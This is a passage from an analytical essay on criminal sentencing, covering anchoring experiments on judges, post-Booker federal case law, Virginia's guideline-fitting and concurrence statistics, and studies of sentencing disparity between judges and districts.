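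American judges react in similar ways. Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich have tested them at judicial conferences since around 2000, mostly with civil cases. Bennett sets out the early results. In one study, 167 federal magistrate judges decided what damages to award an electrician who needed a wheelchair after an accident with a delivery truck. Half of the judges first had to rule on a hopeless motion to dismiss the case because it was worth less than $75,000. They awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 for the others. In a second study, 113 bankruptcy judges set the interest rate on a loan. All of them read that the rate in the original contract was legally irrelevant, but only some read that it was 21 percent. Those judges chose an average of 7.13 percent, compared with 6.33 percent for the rest.

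In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (2015), Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie studied criminal sentencing using hypothetical cases and more than 600 trial judges in three countries. Judges gave shorter sentences when they had to state them in months rather than years. They also gave different sentences for the same crimes depending on which case came first. Every range in the federal Sentencing Table is in months, so the unit, as well as the number, may affect federal sentences.

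Englich found that a suggested number swayed experienced judges as much as it did junior lawyers, and that the judges were more confident in the result. This effect, called anchoring, seems somewhat weaker in criminal cases than in civil ones, according to an analysis quoted in Palo Alto University's *anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences*, and a competing number from the other side reduces it only a little.

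The judges in these experiments all sentenced on paper, without a defendant or victim in the room, and usually with one prominent number. A federal judge sees several, including the statutory maximum and the sentences that the two sides request. The experiments show that a meaningless number can influence a judge's sentence, but not how much of a real guideline range's influence works the same way.

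### Bennett and Scott on the years after Booker

Mark Bennett, a federal trial judge in Iowa who had sentenced more than 4,000 people, thought anchoring explained why his colleagues' sentences changed so little once the guidelines became advisory. He compared the *Koon* years, when the guidelines were binding, with the years after *Gall*. The average sentence was 49 months in both periods. Judges went below the range on their own initiative in 15.4 percent of cases in the first period and 17.4 percent in the second, and the average cut barely changed.

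Bennett found it hard to reconcile how closely judges followed the guidelines with how they talked about them. When the Sentencing Commission surveyed judges in 2010, 22 percent strongly agreed that the guidelines had increased fairness. At least 60 percent thought that facts such as a defendant's age, mental condition or family responsibilities were ordinarily relevant to a sentence outside the range. He argued that if so many judges disliked the guidelines and were free to depart from them, something other than agreement must have kept their sentences close to the range.

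He blamed the order in which judges learn about a case. The presentence report gives the crime first, then the guideline calculation, and only later the person's family, health, education and work. Judges therefore already have the range in mind when they reach the facts most likely to support a lower sentence. Three-quarters of federal trial judges at the time had also never sentenced anyone without guidelines.

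The comparison is weaker than it looks. The 15.4 percent for the *Koon* years includes many cuts that prosecutors wanted. Judge-initiated cuts tripled from their rate of 5.7 percent in the PROTECT Act period, just before *Booker*. The gap between the average guideline minimum and the average sentence kept widening for several years after Bennett's data end. The 22 percent leaves out judges who agreed, but not strongly, that the guidelines had made sentencing fairer.

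Ryan Scott, a law professor, rejected anchoring as the main explanation in 2010, and Bennett tries to answer him. Scott argued that some judges stay in the range because they agree with it, and that others knowingly choose it for institutional reasons, such as keeping sentences uniform across the country. In his data on Boston judges, some left the range far more often after *Booker* while others carried on as before, which suggests that the number did not influence all of them equally. He also thought it strained to call reliance on the range a cognitive error when the law tells judges to start there, and he pointed out that a sentencing file contains other numbers that could act as anchors.

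Bennett accepted that some judges agree with the guidelines, but thought dissatisfaction with them was too widespread for agreement to explain the pattern. As for the other numbers, he replied that in practice the range is nearly always the first number a judge sees, and often the only one.

Judges who simply agreed with the guidelines would not have followed the erroneous Maryland worksheets, so agreement can't be the whole explanation, at least for drug and violent crimes in that state. The pull of the number can't be the whole explanation either, because in drug cases a mistaken month in the recommendation affected the sentence only about half as much as a correct one. But the errors can't show whether judges knew the number was influencing them. A judge who decides, for the sake of uniformity, to sentence near whatever the commission recommends will also follow a wrong worksheet, so the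 deliberate judge Scott describes and the anchored judge Bennett describes would leave the same record.

Judges can't settle by examining their own reasoning whether the recommended number changes their sentences, since most of the junior lawyers who threw the dice also said that the number was irrelevant. Bennett's remedy would produce better evidence, because it would record what each judge had in mind before seeing the guidelines range. He wanted the presentence report to put the guidelines calculation last, and the judge to write down a tentative sentencing range before reading it. The judge would then compare the two ranges and decide how much weight the guidelines deserved. Bennett argued that this needs no new law, because the Supreme Court has said how a sentencing hearing should begin but not how a judge should prepare for one.

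### How the Supreme Court treats the pull

The Supreme Court has treated the influence of an advisory range as legally significant. The defendant in *Peugh v. United States* (2013) had committed bank fraud in 1999 and 2000. The Manual in force then recommended 30–37 months, but the one in force when he was sentenced recommended 70–87, and the judge gave him 70 months. The government argued that a range the judge was free to ignore could not have increased the punishment. Five justices disagreed. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the system after *Booker* works by ensuring that "sentencing decisions are anchored by the Guidelines".

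The Commission data that the Court cited have the same weakness as the crack cocaine example, because judges and commissioners may change their minds together. But it was enough for the Court that the harsher Manual created a significant risk of a longer sentence, so it did not need to measure the effect.

Sotomayor used "anchored" approvingly. Four days later, in *United States v. Ingram*, Judge Guido Calabresi of the federal appeals court in New York distinguished two senses of the word. He wrote that judges who deliberately use the range as a starting point are doing what the law requires, but that they err if they give it too much weight merely because it supplies the first numbers.

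*Molina-Martinez v. United States* (2016) involved a mistake much like the ones in Maryland. The probation office had miscounted Saul Molina-Martinez's criminal history points, which put his range at 77–96 months instead of 70–87. Nobody noticed, and his own lawyer asked for 77 months, the bottom of the wrong range. The judge agreed. The error came to light on appeal, but the court let the sentence stand because 77 months was also inside the correct range and Molina-Martinez had no further proof that the mistake had made a difference.

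The Supreme Court reversed. It held that in most cases a defendant who shows that the judge used too high a range has shown a reasonable probability of a different sentence, and needs no other evidence. The Court in effect presumed that the judge was more like Judge B than Judge A. The presumption does not hold if the record shows that the judge would have chosen the same sentence whatever the range.

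## Recommendations drawn from past sentences and recommendations set by policy

Worksheet errors in Maryland changed sentences, so a recommended number has some influence of its own. That influence doesn't explain why judges follow some recommendations much more often than others, which probably depends partly on where the number comes from. A commission can work out what judges have usually given in similar cases and recommend that, or a legislature can decide what the punishment ought to be. Virginia mostly bases its recommendations on past sentences, but its legislature fixed part of the recommendation for people with violent records, so the same judges, using the same forms, receive both kinds.

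### How Virginia fits the recommendation to past sentences

Virginia abolished parole for felonies committed from 1995 on. Until then a prisoner could leave after serving as little as a quarter of the sentence, so an announced sentence was a poor guide to time in prison. The state's sentencing commission based its recommendations for nonviolent offenders on the time similar offenders had actually served. A judge who followed these recommendations would announce a much shorter sentence than before, but the offender would spend about as long in prison as under the old system.

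The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Re-analysis of Virginia's Sentencing Guidelines and Midpoint Enhancements for Violent Offenders* (2022) explains how analysts turn past sentences into points. They usually take the latest five years of cases from one of 17 groups of crimes, such as larceny or assault. First, they look for the facts that best separate people who got more than six months from people who got less. Then, for the longer sentences, they estimate how many months each fact added. Two analysts build separate models and reconcile them.

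Facts that predict sentences become lines on a worksheet, but the commission never uses race, education or employment, even if they are predictive. On the worksheet for sentence length, each point is one month, and the total is the midpoint of the recommended range. The range generally covers the middle half of past sentences for people with the same crime and record.

Recommendations drawn from past sentences can match those sentences very closely. In its 2025 report, the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission proposed new larceny worksheets built from a sample of 1,212 cases. Judges had sent the defendant to jail or prison in 63.1 percent of those cases, and the new worksheets recommend jail or prison in 63.7 percent. The average term judges imposed was 13.1 months, and the average recommended term was 13.2 months.

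Judges must review the worksheets and give a written reason for any sentence outside the range, but they do not have to follow the recommendation. Nobody can appeal on the ground that a judge ignored the guidelines or explained a departure badly. A bill to let appeal courts review the explanations failed in 2022 (Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, 2022).

### What Virginia counts as concurrence

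In fiscal 2025, Virginia judges concurred with the recommendation in 81.4 percent of 17,866 cases, went below it in 9.6 percent and went above it in 9.0 percent. The concurrence rate has stayed near 80 percent for more than a decade. In fiscal 2018 it was 82 percent, with 8.9 percent below and 9.2 percent above, by the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's count.

Some sentences outside the printed range count as concurring:

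- The commission allows for rounding, generally up to 5 percent. A two-year sentence concurs with a range that ends at one year and eleven months.
- A judge may sentence someone to the time already spent in jail. This usually concurs if the guidelines recommended a short jail term, and also if they recommended probation.
- A judge may choose an alternative to prison for someone whose risk score is low enough for the guidelines to recommend one.

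Virginia is stricter than Maryland about plea agreements. It counts a sentence outside the range as a departure even if the two sides agreed on it. From fiscal 2018 to 2022, judges cited a plea agreement in about a third of departures above the range and about a third of those below it.

The commission also left out some of the 23,097 worksheets it received for fiscal 2025: 963 with errors and 4,267 in which the judge had deferred the finding of guilt, as the law allows for some first-time drug offenders. In its 2022 report, the commission had counted first-offender cases as concurring. Counting all 4,267 that way would raise the 2025 concurrence rate from 81.4 to 85.0 percent.

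### Moving the number toward the judges

Each year the commission looks at where judges depart, in which direction, and for what stated reasons. If many judges go below the range for a particular crime, the recommendation may be too high. The commission then analyses recent sentences and puts any change in its December report to the legislature. The change takes effect the following July unless the legislature intervenes.

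The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *New Guidelines Modification for Substantial Assistance, Acceptance of Responsibility* (2021) describes one such change, which came from a 2020 study of departures in which judges had cited help to the authorities, acceptance of responsibility or remorse. Since July 2021, a judge who finds any of these lowers the bottom of the range to zero if it is three years or less, and by half if it is higher. The midpoint and the top stay the same. A range of two to five years becomes zero to five, so even a sentence of probation falls within the guidelines.

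The federal system also rewards defendants for accepting responsibility, as when it took two levels off for our bank robber. But 97 percent of federal defendants get some reduction for it, so it hardly distinguishes one defendant from another, according to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Modification for Substantial Assistance, Acceptance of Responsibility or Expression of Remorse* (2021). In Virginia, the judge decides in each case whether the defendant has accepted responsibility.

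Judges made this finding in 17.8 percent of cases in fiscal 2025. In just over half of those, the sentence was below the original range and the adjustment brought it into concurrence. In the rest, the sentence was already inside the original range. The effect on the published rate is therefore about

17.8% × ½ ≈ 8.9 points.

The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission regards the near balance between high and low departures as a sign that its recommendations still match typical sentences. Without the adjustment, concurrence would have been about 72 percent, with 18.5 percent of sentences below the range and 9.0 percent above, or about two low departures for every high one.

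Although the rate has stayed at 80 percent, the comparable rate has therefore probably fallen by four to ten points since 2018, when judges had no such adjustment. The size of the fall depends on how one treats the deferred cases. Judges also became less likely to give more than six months when the guidelines recommended it. In 2018, 86.4 percent of people with that recommendation got more than six months, compared with 75.9 percent in 2025. The share who got probation instead nearly doubled, from 5.8 to 11.4 percent.

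Some of these judges may have gone below the original range only because the adjustment let them do so without departing, but it is hard to tell how many. Judges also seem to make the finding much more freely than they used to cite the reasons behind it. From fiscal 2018 to 2022 they cited cooperation in 6.0 percent of downward departures, and remorse or acceptance of responsibility in 3.5 percent. In 2025 the adjustment covered nearly half of all sentences below the original range. The earlier figures may be too low, since a judge who wrote only "plea agreement" may also have thought the person was sorry, and the adjustment already existed in the last of those five years.

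### The guidelines that judges did not follow

Basing recommendations on past sentences doesn't guarantee that judges will agree with them. Virginia has separate guidelines for people who break the conditions of their probation, which the commission also based on past decisions. When they took effect in 2004, only 37 percent of sentences fell inside the range. Two revisions raised the rate to about 53 percent by fiscal 2008, and it stayed between 49 and 56 percent until 2021.

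Judges departed from these ranges in both directions. In 2011, 23.5 percent of sentences fell below the range and 23.2 percent above it. That suggests judges were treating similar violations very differently. If so, no narrow range could have covered most of the sentences, wherever the commission set it.

The commission surveyed the state's circuit judges in 2018, and nearly 90 percent replied. It then studied several years of cases and rebuilt the worksheets, adding violations that involve a new conviction. The new version took effect in July 2021.

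| Type of violation | Within range, fiscal 2014–18 | July–December 2021 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First technical | 55.0% | 98.8% | 97.0% |
| Second technical | 56.8% | 97.2% | 90.0% |
| Third or later technical | 35.4% | 69.3% | 75.9% |
| Special condition | 56.5% | 79.4% | 79.1% |
| New misdemeanor | not covered | 84.5% | 85.1% |
| New felony | not covered | 78.6% | 82.5% |
| All | 55.2% | 85.5% | 85.5% |

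A technical violation means breaking a rule, such as the one requiring people to report to their probation officer, without a new conviction. The 2025 figures for second and third violations include some cases of absconding or possessing a gun that the earlier columns leave out.

The jump in the last row overstates the improvement. A law that took effect on the same day generally forbids jail for a first technical violation and caps it at 14 days for a second. The commission wrote these limits into the recommendations, so judges who obeyed the law also concurred with the recommendations. Without the capped cases, the concurrence rate was 79.8 percent in late 2021 and 81.7 percent in 2025.

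Third technical violations and special conditions give the fairest comparison, because the old guidelines covered them and the new caps don't apply. Concurrence rose by 34 and 23 points, respectively, in the first six months. Some of that gain may come from wider ranges, since a judge who sees good prospects of rehabilitation can now lower the bottom of the range to time already served. But the commission had also changed what the worksheets measured after asking judges what was wrong with them, and that change probably explains part of a gain this large.

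### When the legislature sets the number

Virginia's method has one large exception. Since 1995, a statute has increased scores by 100 to 500 percent for people with a current or past conviction for a violent felony. Nobody derived these percentages from sentencing data. Suppose a man convicted of drug possession would score 12 months for that crime. If he has a past conviction for a violent felony that carries a maximum of 40 years or more, the statute adds 300 percent, and his score becomes 48 months.

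About one felony defendant in five receives an enhancement of this kind. From fiscal 2018 to 2022, judges concurred with the guidelines in 84.5 percent of cases without one and went below the range in 7.7 percent. In cases with one, they concurred in 70.6 percent and went below the range in 23.4 percent.

Violent crimes differ from other crimes in many ways, so it is better to compare people convicted of the same drug crime, which the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's figures allow. In the table, a "lesser" violent record means a past violent felony with a maximum sentence below 40 years, and a "serious" one means a maximum of 40 years or more. Both drug crimes in the table involve the most strictly controlled drugs, such as heroin and cocaine.

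| Crime and record | Increase set by statute | Cases | Within range | Below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possession, no violent record | none | 32,892 | 88.7% | 6.2% |
| Possession, lesser violent record | 100% | 1,552 | 68.9% | 28.4% |
| Possession, serious violent record | 300% | 376 | 52.9% | 44.9% |
| Selling for profit, no violent record | none | 2,171 | 87.1% | 7.5% |
| Selling for profit, lesser violent record | 200% | 358 | 59.2% | 38.5% |
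| Selling for profit, serious violent record | 400% | 65 | 38.5% | 56.9% |

Judges follow the recommendation less often as the increase for a violent record grows, and nearly all their departures are downward. They seem much more likely to be objecting to the size of the increase than to be having trouble sentencing people with violent records consistently, since that should have produced departures in both directions.

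Judges gave longer sentences to people with violent records, but the increase was smaller than the statute recommended. Among people in the larceny sample who went to jail or prison, the average term was 10.4 months for those with no violent record, 19.2 months for those with a less serious one and 26.0 months for those with a serious one. The terms for the two violent groups were 1.8 and 2.5 times as long as the term for the first group, while the statute multiplies the score for the main offense by two and by four. These are raw averages, and people with violent records probably differed in other ways too.

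Since July 2023 the commission has been able to base the enhancements on sentencing data, and it did so in the proposed larceny worksheets. The average recommendation for people with a serious violent record is 24.9 months, close to what judges already gave.

The gap between cases with and without an enhancement narrowed from 14 points in the earlier period to about six by fiscal 2025. The remorse adjustment probably explains much of the narrowing, because it matters most when the judge considers the bottom of the range too high. Leaving out deferred cases also lowered the rate for people without violent records.

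### Crack cocaine, child pornography and drug trafficking

The federal Commission also started from past sentences, except for drug offenses. In 1986 Congress set mandatory minimums by weight and treated one gram of crack as equal to 100 grams of powder cocaine. Five grams of crack or 500 grams of powder carried a sentence of at least five years. The Commission used the same ratio throughout its drug guideline, including for amounts that triggered no minimum.

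Derrick Kimbrough pleaded guilty in Virginia to federal crack, powder and gun charges. His guideline range was 228–270 months. If all the cocaine had been powder, the range would have been 97–106 months. The judge thought the crack guideline produced unjust results and gave him 180 months, the lowest sentence the statutes allowed. The appeal court held that a judge could not sentence outside the range because of a disagreement with the crack policy, but the Supreme Court held in *Kimbrough v. United States* (2007) that a judge could.

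Before *Kimbrough*, it was clear that a judge could reject the range as wrong for a particular defendant. The decision let judges also reject it as wrong for ordinary crack cases. One reason the Court gave was that the crack guidelines "do not exemplify the Commission's exercise of its characteristic institutional role", because the Commission had relied on the statutory minimums instead of data and experience. The Court suggested that appeal courts might look more closely when a judge rejects a guideline that the Commission did build from evidence. In 2010 Congress reduced the ratio to 18 to 1. The Commission's 2025 table of crimes puts all drug trafficking in one row, so it gives no separate rate for crack.

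Child pornography is another crime for which Congress pushed the guideline up, and in 2003 it wrote some of the increases itself. Judges sentenced within the range in 37.8 percent of these cases in fiscal 2025, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission. Prosecutors' motions for cooperation accounted for only 1.8 percent of cases, while variances accounted for 57.1 percent. Nearly all the variances were downward, with a median cut of 37 months, or a third of the range's minimum. A common complaint is that the guideline adds levels for facts present in nearly every case, such as using a computer. Like the federal credit for accepting responsibility, these increases do little to separate worse cases from milder ones.

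The rate for drug trafficking was lower still, at 29.0 percent, but another 19.5 percent of the sentences were below the range for cooperation and 4.5 percent under fast-track programs. Leaving out both groups, whose reductions depend on the prosecutor, gives a better comparison:

| Crime, fiscal 2025 | Within range, all cases | Within range, without cooperation and fast-track cases |
|---|---|---|
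| Drug trafficking | 29.0% | 38.2% |
| Child pornography | 37.8% | 38.5% |
| Robbery | 40.5% | 44.7% |
| Fraud and theft | 42.4% | 49.3% |
| Firearms | 50.0% | 52.8% |

The figures for drug trafficking and child pornography are almost the same, and lower than those for the other three crimes. Robbery is only six points higher, however, and Congress has influenced the fraud and firearms guidelines as well. Prosecutors also supported some of the remaining below-range sentences. The federal figures fit the idea that judges resist numbers set by policy, but Virginia's enhancements are much better evidence for it.

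### Whether a fitted number changes anything

One could argue that Virginia's high concurrence rate means very little. Judges agree with the recommendation because it describes what they already do, and when they stop agreeing, the commission changes it. The rate would then measure how well the commission fits its worksheets to judges' practice. For example, the remorse adjustment could add nine points to the rate without changing any sentences.

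This is probably right about the average sentence, which a fitted recommendation is supposed to leave unchanged, but it is less convincing about judges who are far from the average. If a range covers the middle half of past sentences and judges don't change how they sentence, about half of their new sentences should fall inside it. In fiscal 2025, when the guidelines recommended jail or prison and the judge imposed it, 83.1 percent of the terms were in the range. Guidelines are meant to move judges with unusual habits toward the middle, and some of those judges may have moved.

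The comparison with one half is rough. Rounding, the lowered bottoms of the ranges, and the wide ranges for short jail terms all add to the 83.1 percent. On the assault worksheet, for instance, one recommendation runs from one day to three months. The comparison also assumes that sentencing practice hasn't shifted since the commission last fitted the range.

The commission can no longer observe what judges would do without guidelines, because each new worksheet is based on sentences that judges gave after seeing the old recommendation. Judges had seen a quadrupled score when they gave people with serious violent records 26 months for larceny. If that score raised their sentences, some of the statute's increase will remain in the new worksheets and look like ordinary judicial practice.

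A recommendation that judges often reject can still influence their sentences, as it did for Judge C. The statute steeply raised the range for people convicted of drug possession who had a serious violent record, and more than half of them still got a sentence within it. The federal child pornography guideline may have had a larger effect. Subtracting the average judge-initiated cut after *Gall* from the average minimum leaves about 71 months, twice the minimum of the *Koon* years. The two averages cover slightly different cases, and the crimes that reached court may have become more serious. Even so, judges who rejected this guideline probably gave much longer sentences than they would have before Congress raised it.

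## Differences between judges, courts and generations of judges

Suppose two courthouses each have a within-range rate of 50 percent. In the first, all ten judges stay in the range in about half of their cases. In the second, five judges always stay in it and five never do. A defendant's chance of a within-range sentence depends on the judge only in the second courthouse. State and national rates can hide the same kind of split.

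### How random assignment isolates the judge

Interjudge disparity is the difference in sentences that comes from which judge gets the case. It can be estimated without deciding which sentences were right, by comparing judges' average sentences in courts that assign cases at random. Most federal trial courts do this, partly to share out the work and partly to stop lawyers from choosing a sympathetic judge. Over several hundred cases, two judges in the same courthouse should then see about the same mix of crimes, so a difference in their averages is unlikely to arise because one handled more serious cases. If one judge's sentences average 60 months and the other's 52, the eight-month difference most likely comes from the judges.

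Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, used random assignment to compare judges before and after the federal guidelines. They counted only differences that depend on which judge decides the case. This excluded the longer sentences for crack than for powder cocaine, however unfair they might be, because the same rule applied to every judge.

In 1986–87, the average sentences of two typical judges in the same courthouse differed by about 17 percent, or 4.9 months. In 1988–93, they differed by about 11 percent, or 3.9 months. The gap shrank more in percentage terms than in months because the average sentence rose from about 29 months to about 35, as calculated from these figures.

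The guidelines probably account for only part of the drop in differences between judges. Congress was also passing mandatory minimums in those years, which can have the same effect. The comparison also uses the sentences judges announced rather than the time people served. Parole boards may already have evened out some of the differences in time served before the guidelines, so that gap could have shrunk by less.

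Yang cites a second before-and-after study, Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback's *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (1999), which found that the judge accounted for 2.32 percent of the variation in sentences in 1984–85 and 1.24 percent in 1994–95. Crimes differ so much that sentences range from probation to life, so a six-month difference between two judges accounts for little of the total variation, even though it means six more months for the defendant.

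### Ten judges in Boston

Ryan Scott's argument against anchoring drew on data from the federal courthouse in Boston. He studied 2,262 sentences given by ten judges who served there continuously from 2001 to 2008. Some, whom he called "business as usual" judges, went below the guideline range in about 16 percent of cases before *Booker* and about as often afterwards. The "free at last" judges went below it three or four times as often after *Booker* as before, and one did so in 53 percent of cases.

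If five of the judges had stayed at 16 percent and the other five had moved to 53, the courthouse average would have been 34.5 percent, a rate that none of them had. In cases without a mandatory minimum, the gap between the average sentences of the more lenient and the more severe judges grew to over two years. All ten worked under the same law and drew from the same caseload, so neither the law nor the caseload can explain why some judges changed and others did not.

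The ten Boston judges Scott studied are too few to represent the country, and Yang's later data show that disparity grew more in Boston than in the average courthouse. In cases without a mandatory minimum, the share of variation that Scott attributed to the judge rose from 1.4 to 8.0 percent, but his model for the last period was not statistically significant. The courthouse had no turnover in those years, so Scott could not study judges who arrived after *Booker*.

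### Yang's national comparison

The Sentencing Commission removes judges' identities from the data it publishes, so Yang combined three sets of records for fiscal 2000 to 2009. The Commission's files describe the crime, the score and the sentence. Records from the Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse, a research group at Syracuse University, link each sentence to a judge, and the Federal Judicial Center has the judges' biographies. Yang matched the Commission's cases to the clearinghouse's by court, month, type of crime, prison term, fine and a few other details, and linked 636,063 of them, more than 90 percent.

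Yang also tested whether courts assigned cases at random by checking whether judges in the same courthouse had defendants of similar sex, age, race, number of dependents and schooling. After excluding courthouses that failed this test, courthouses with only one active judge, and judges with very few cases, Yang had 270,334 cases from 163 courthouses. The published version, *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime* (Yang, 2014), covers almost 400,000 defendants and reaches the same main result.

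The model has this form:

sentence = effect of the crime, score and defendant + effect of the courthouse and date + effect of the judge

Judges' effects average zero within a courthouse, and Yang estimated their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread around that average. If the standard deviation is five months, a judge harsher than about 84 percent of colleagues gives a sentence five months longer than the average judge would in the same case.

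| Period | Prison term | Prison term, no mandatory minimum charged | Chance of a below-range sentence, cooperation cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2000 to April 2003: binding, deferential review | 2.6 months | 1.6 months | 4.3 points |
| May 2003 to January 2005: binding, strict review | 4.0 months | 3.2 months | 3.2 points |
| January 2005 to November 2007: advisory | 4.7 months | 2.4 months | 5.9 points |
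| December 2007 to September 2009: advisory, after *Gall* | 5.3 months | 3.3 months | 7.4 points |

Yang's main finding is that disparity between judges, measured by the standard deviation, doubled from 2.6 to 5.3 months. The expected difference between two randomly chosen judges is about 1.13 times the standard deviation, so it rose from roughly 3 months to 6. The 6-month difference is larger than the 4.9 months that Anderson and colleagues found for the period before the guidelines, but the studies control for different things and cannot be compared closely.

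*Booker* can't have caused all of the doubling, because about half of it came earlier, while the guidelines were binding and appeal courts were reviewing departures strictly. In cases without a mandatory minimum, the whole increase came before *Booker*. Part of the explanation may be that Yang's second period includes the confused months after *Blakely*. The estimates are also imprecise, and the margins of error for the first two periods overlap.

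The last column tracks changes in the law much more closely. When review was strict, judges differed least in how often they went below the range. The spread more than doubled, from 3.2 to 7.4 points, once the guidelines were advisory and *Gall* had relaxed review. On this evidence, looser rules made judges differ more in how often they left the range, but the rules' effect on sentence length is less certain.

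Yang's figures may understate the differences between judges because the model controls for the offense level, which the judge helps to set. They therefore leave out differences that arise because some judges give shorter sentences by finding fewer aggravating facts. The figures for all cases may also overstate the differences, because they include some decisions by prosecutors. Random assignment should give every judge in a courthouse about the same share of cases with a mandatory minimum, but the shares differed, and they differed more after *Gall*. Yang suspects that some prosecutors added such charges after learning which judge they had drawn.

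### Judges who never worked under binding guidelines

Judges appointed after *Booker* have never had to follow the guideline range. Yang compared these newer judges with colleagues in the same courthouse who sentenced similar defendants around the same time.

| Newer judges compared with colleagues | All cases | No mandatory minimum charged |
|---|---|---|
| Below-range sentences, cooperation cases left out | +4.6 points | +7.1 points |
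| Above-range sentences | +2.4 points | +0.3 points* |
| Average prison term | +1.0 month* | −1.0 month* |

\* Too small to tell apart from zero.

Newer judges left the range more often. Across all cases they did so in both directions, so their average sentences were not detectably longer or shorter. Politics does not seem to be the cause, because the difference remained when Yang compared only judges appointed by George W. Bush, who made appointments both before and after *Booker*. Yang attributes the difference to the range being a weaker anchor for judges who never had to obey it.

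That would make following the range partly a habit, but other results in the same data do not fit a simple habit explanation. If the habit grew stronger with use, judges with more years under binding guidelines should have gone below the range less often after *Booker*, and Yang found no such pattern. Judges appointed before 1987, who had once sentenced without any guidelines, were 2.7 percentage points less likely than others to go below the range. Perhaps it matters whether a judge ever had to treat the range as binding, but not for how long. However, the newer judges had at most five years on the bench when the data end, and many had probably spent years as lawyers under the binding system.

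The gap between generations is also smaller than the ordinary gap between colleagues. After *Gall*, a judge one standard deviation more lenient than average was 7.4 percentage points more likely to give a below-range sentence, while a newer judge was 4.6 points more likely to do so. If newer judges were handling a quarter of all cases by 2011, their extra departures would have raised the national rate of below-range sentences by only about 1.2 points (4.6 × ¼). The rate of judge-initiated cuts rose by 6.1 points between the first year after *Booker* and fiscal 2011, so on that assumption most of the rise must have come from judges who had worked under binding guidelines and changed how they sentenced.

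The gap between the average sentence and the average guideline minimum stopped widening around 2014, though partly because the Commission lowered some ranges. If habit were the main thing keeping sentences near the guideline range, the gap should have kept widening as older judges retired.

A judge's sex and the party of the appointing president explain some of the remaining differences. In the nearly three years after *Booker*, female judges shortened their sentences by about 1.7 months relative to male judges in the same courthouse, but this change was no longer detectable after *Gall*. After *Gall*, the gap between Democratic and Republican appointees in how often they went below the range without a cooperation motion widened by 2.7 percentage points.

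Judges can differ more from one another without treating Black and white defendants more unequally. Researchers disagree about whether *Booker* widened the racial gap in sentences, and the claim that it did remains unproven. Yang (2015), in *Free at Last*, found that Black defendants received two months more in prison than comparable white defendants after *Booker*, a 4 percent increase in average sentence length. Joshua Fischman and Max Schanzenbach argued in 2012 that recent increases in the gap came mainly from mandatory minimums, and that judges' discretion may have softened them. Sonja Starr and Marit Rehavi, in passages quoted by the Washington Sentencing Guidelines Commission, found no convincing evidence that the gap had grown and a small drop in disparity just after the ruling. The U.S. Sentencing Commission reported in 2017 that the larger gap of the first years after *Booker* had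 persisted, but Justice Roundtable's *USSC Report on Racial Disparity Is Flawed and Being Misused* (2018) countered that the gap had narrowed significantly since the ruling. Much of the dispute is about what to hold constant. A study that compares people with the same guideline range and the same mandatory minimum assumes that the prosecutor's charges reflect the crime, yet Rehavi and Starr found that Black defendants were more than twice as likely as similar white defendants to face a mandatory minimum.

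### Thirty cities

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) extends the comparison of judges to 2017. It covers 143,589 cases and 413 judges in 30 cities, and measures how far each sentence is above or below the bottom of the guideline range, as a percentage of that minimum. If our bank robber gets 48 months when his range starts at 57, the difference is −16 percent. The Commission compared each judge's average difference with the average for the judge's city. A judge who averages −16 percent in a city that averages −10 is six percentage points more lenient than the city's average. The Commission left out cooperation and fast-track departures, and cases where a mandatory minimum had replaced the guideline minimum.

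Differences between judges grew in most of the cities after *Booker* and again after *Gall*, and continued to grow after 2011, but more slowly. The largest increases tended to be in the cities with the most judges. If the difference is measured as the gap between the harshest and most lenient judges, this may be partly because a larger group is more likely to include someone extreme. The study also included judges with as few as 50 sentences in a period, whose averages depend partly on chance. But the standard deviation, which depends less on the number of judges, also rose in most of the cities, according to Law360, a legal news service.

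In Oklahoma City, by contrast, the differences between judges were smaller than just after *Booker*, even though the average sentence went from a little over 7 percent below the guideline minimum after *Gall* to more than 19 percent below it after 2011. The judges moved away from the guidelines more or less together, so a falling within-range rate is not by itself evidence that sentences have become less uniform.

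A judge can also be harsh by local standards and still sentence below the guidelines. Stephen Lee pointed out in a Law360 article that no Manhattan judge's average sentence reached the guideline minimum, and that in Chicago the average reached it for only one of 24 judges.

### From 12 to 75 percent

The share of sentences within the guideline range varies widely among the 94 federal judicial districts. In fiscal 2025, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, it was 75.0 percent in the Southern District of Georgia (204 of 272 cases), 35.1 percent in the Northern District of Georgia, which includes Atlanta, and 11.8 percent in the Northern District of California (43 of 364).

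The mix of cases explains some of this. At the national rates for each crime, a district with only immigration cases would be at 69.8 percent, and one with only drug trafficking cases at 29.0 percent. But the lowest national rate for any of the thirty types of crime is 22.6 percent, for bribery, so no mix of crimes could bring a district down to 11.8 percent if its judges sentenced each type as judges do nationally. Crimes of the same type can still differ between places. A typical fraud in San Francisco, for example, may not resemble one in Savannah.

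Looking at how sentences left the range helps to separate the causes.

| District, fiscal 2025 | Within range | Cooperation | Fast-track | Other downward departure | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Georgia | 75.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 11.4% |
| Northern California | 11.8% | 12.1% | 0.0% | 4.1% | 71.7% |
| Western Texas | 76.4% | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 21.0% |
| Southern California | 27.4% | 4.9% | 48.1% | 9.1% | 10.3% |

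Prosecutors in Southern Georgia and Northern California rewarded cooperation about equally often, and nearly all of the difference between the two districts is in variances. Prosecutors support some variances, so judges are not responsible for the whole 60-point gap, but a gap that large must be due in good part to them.

On the Mexican border, the Western Texas district seems to follow the guidelines almost three times as often as Southern California, yet its judges used variances twice as often. Southern California's prosecutors ran a large fast-track program, and Western Texas had almost none. Excluding the fast-track cases halves the gap, with within-range rates of 53 percent in Southern California and 76 percent in Western Texas.

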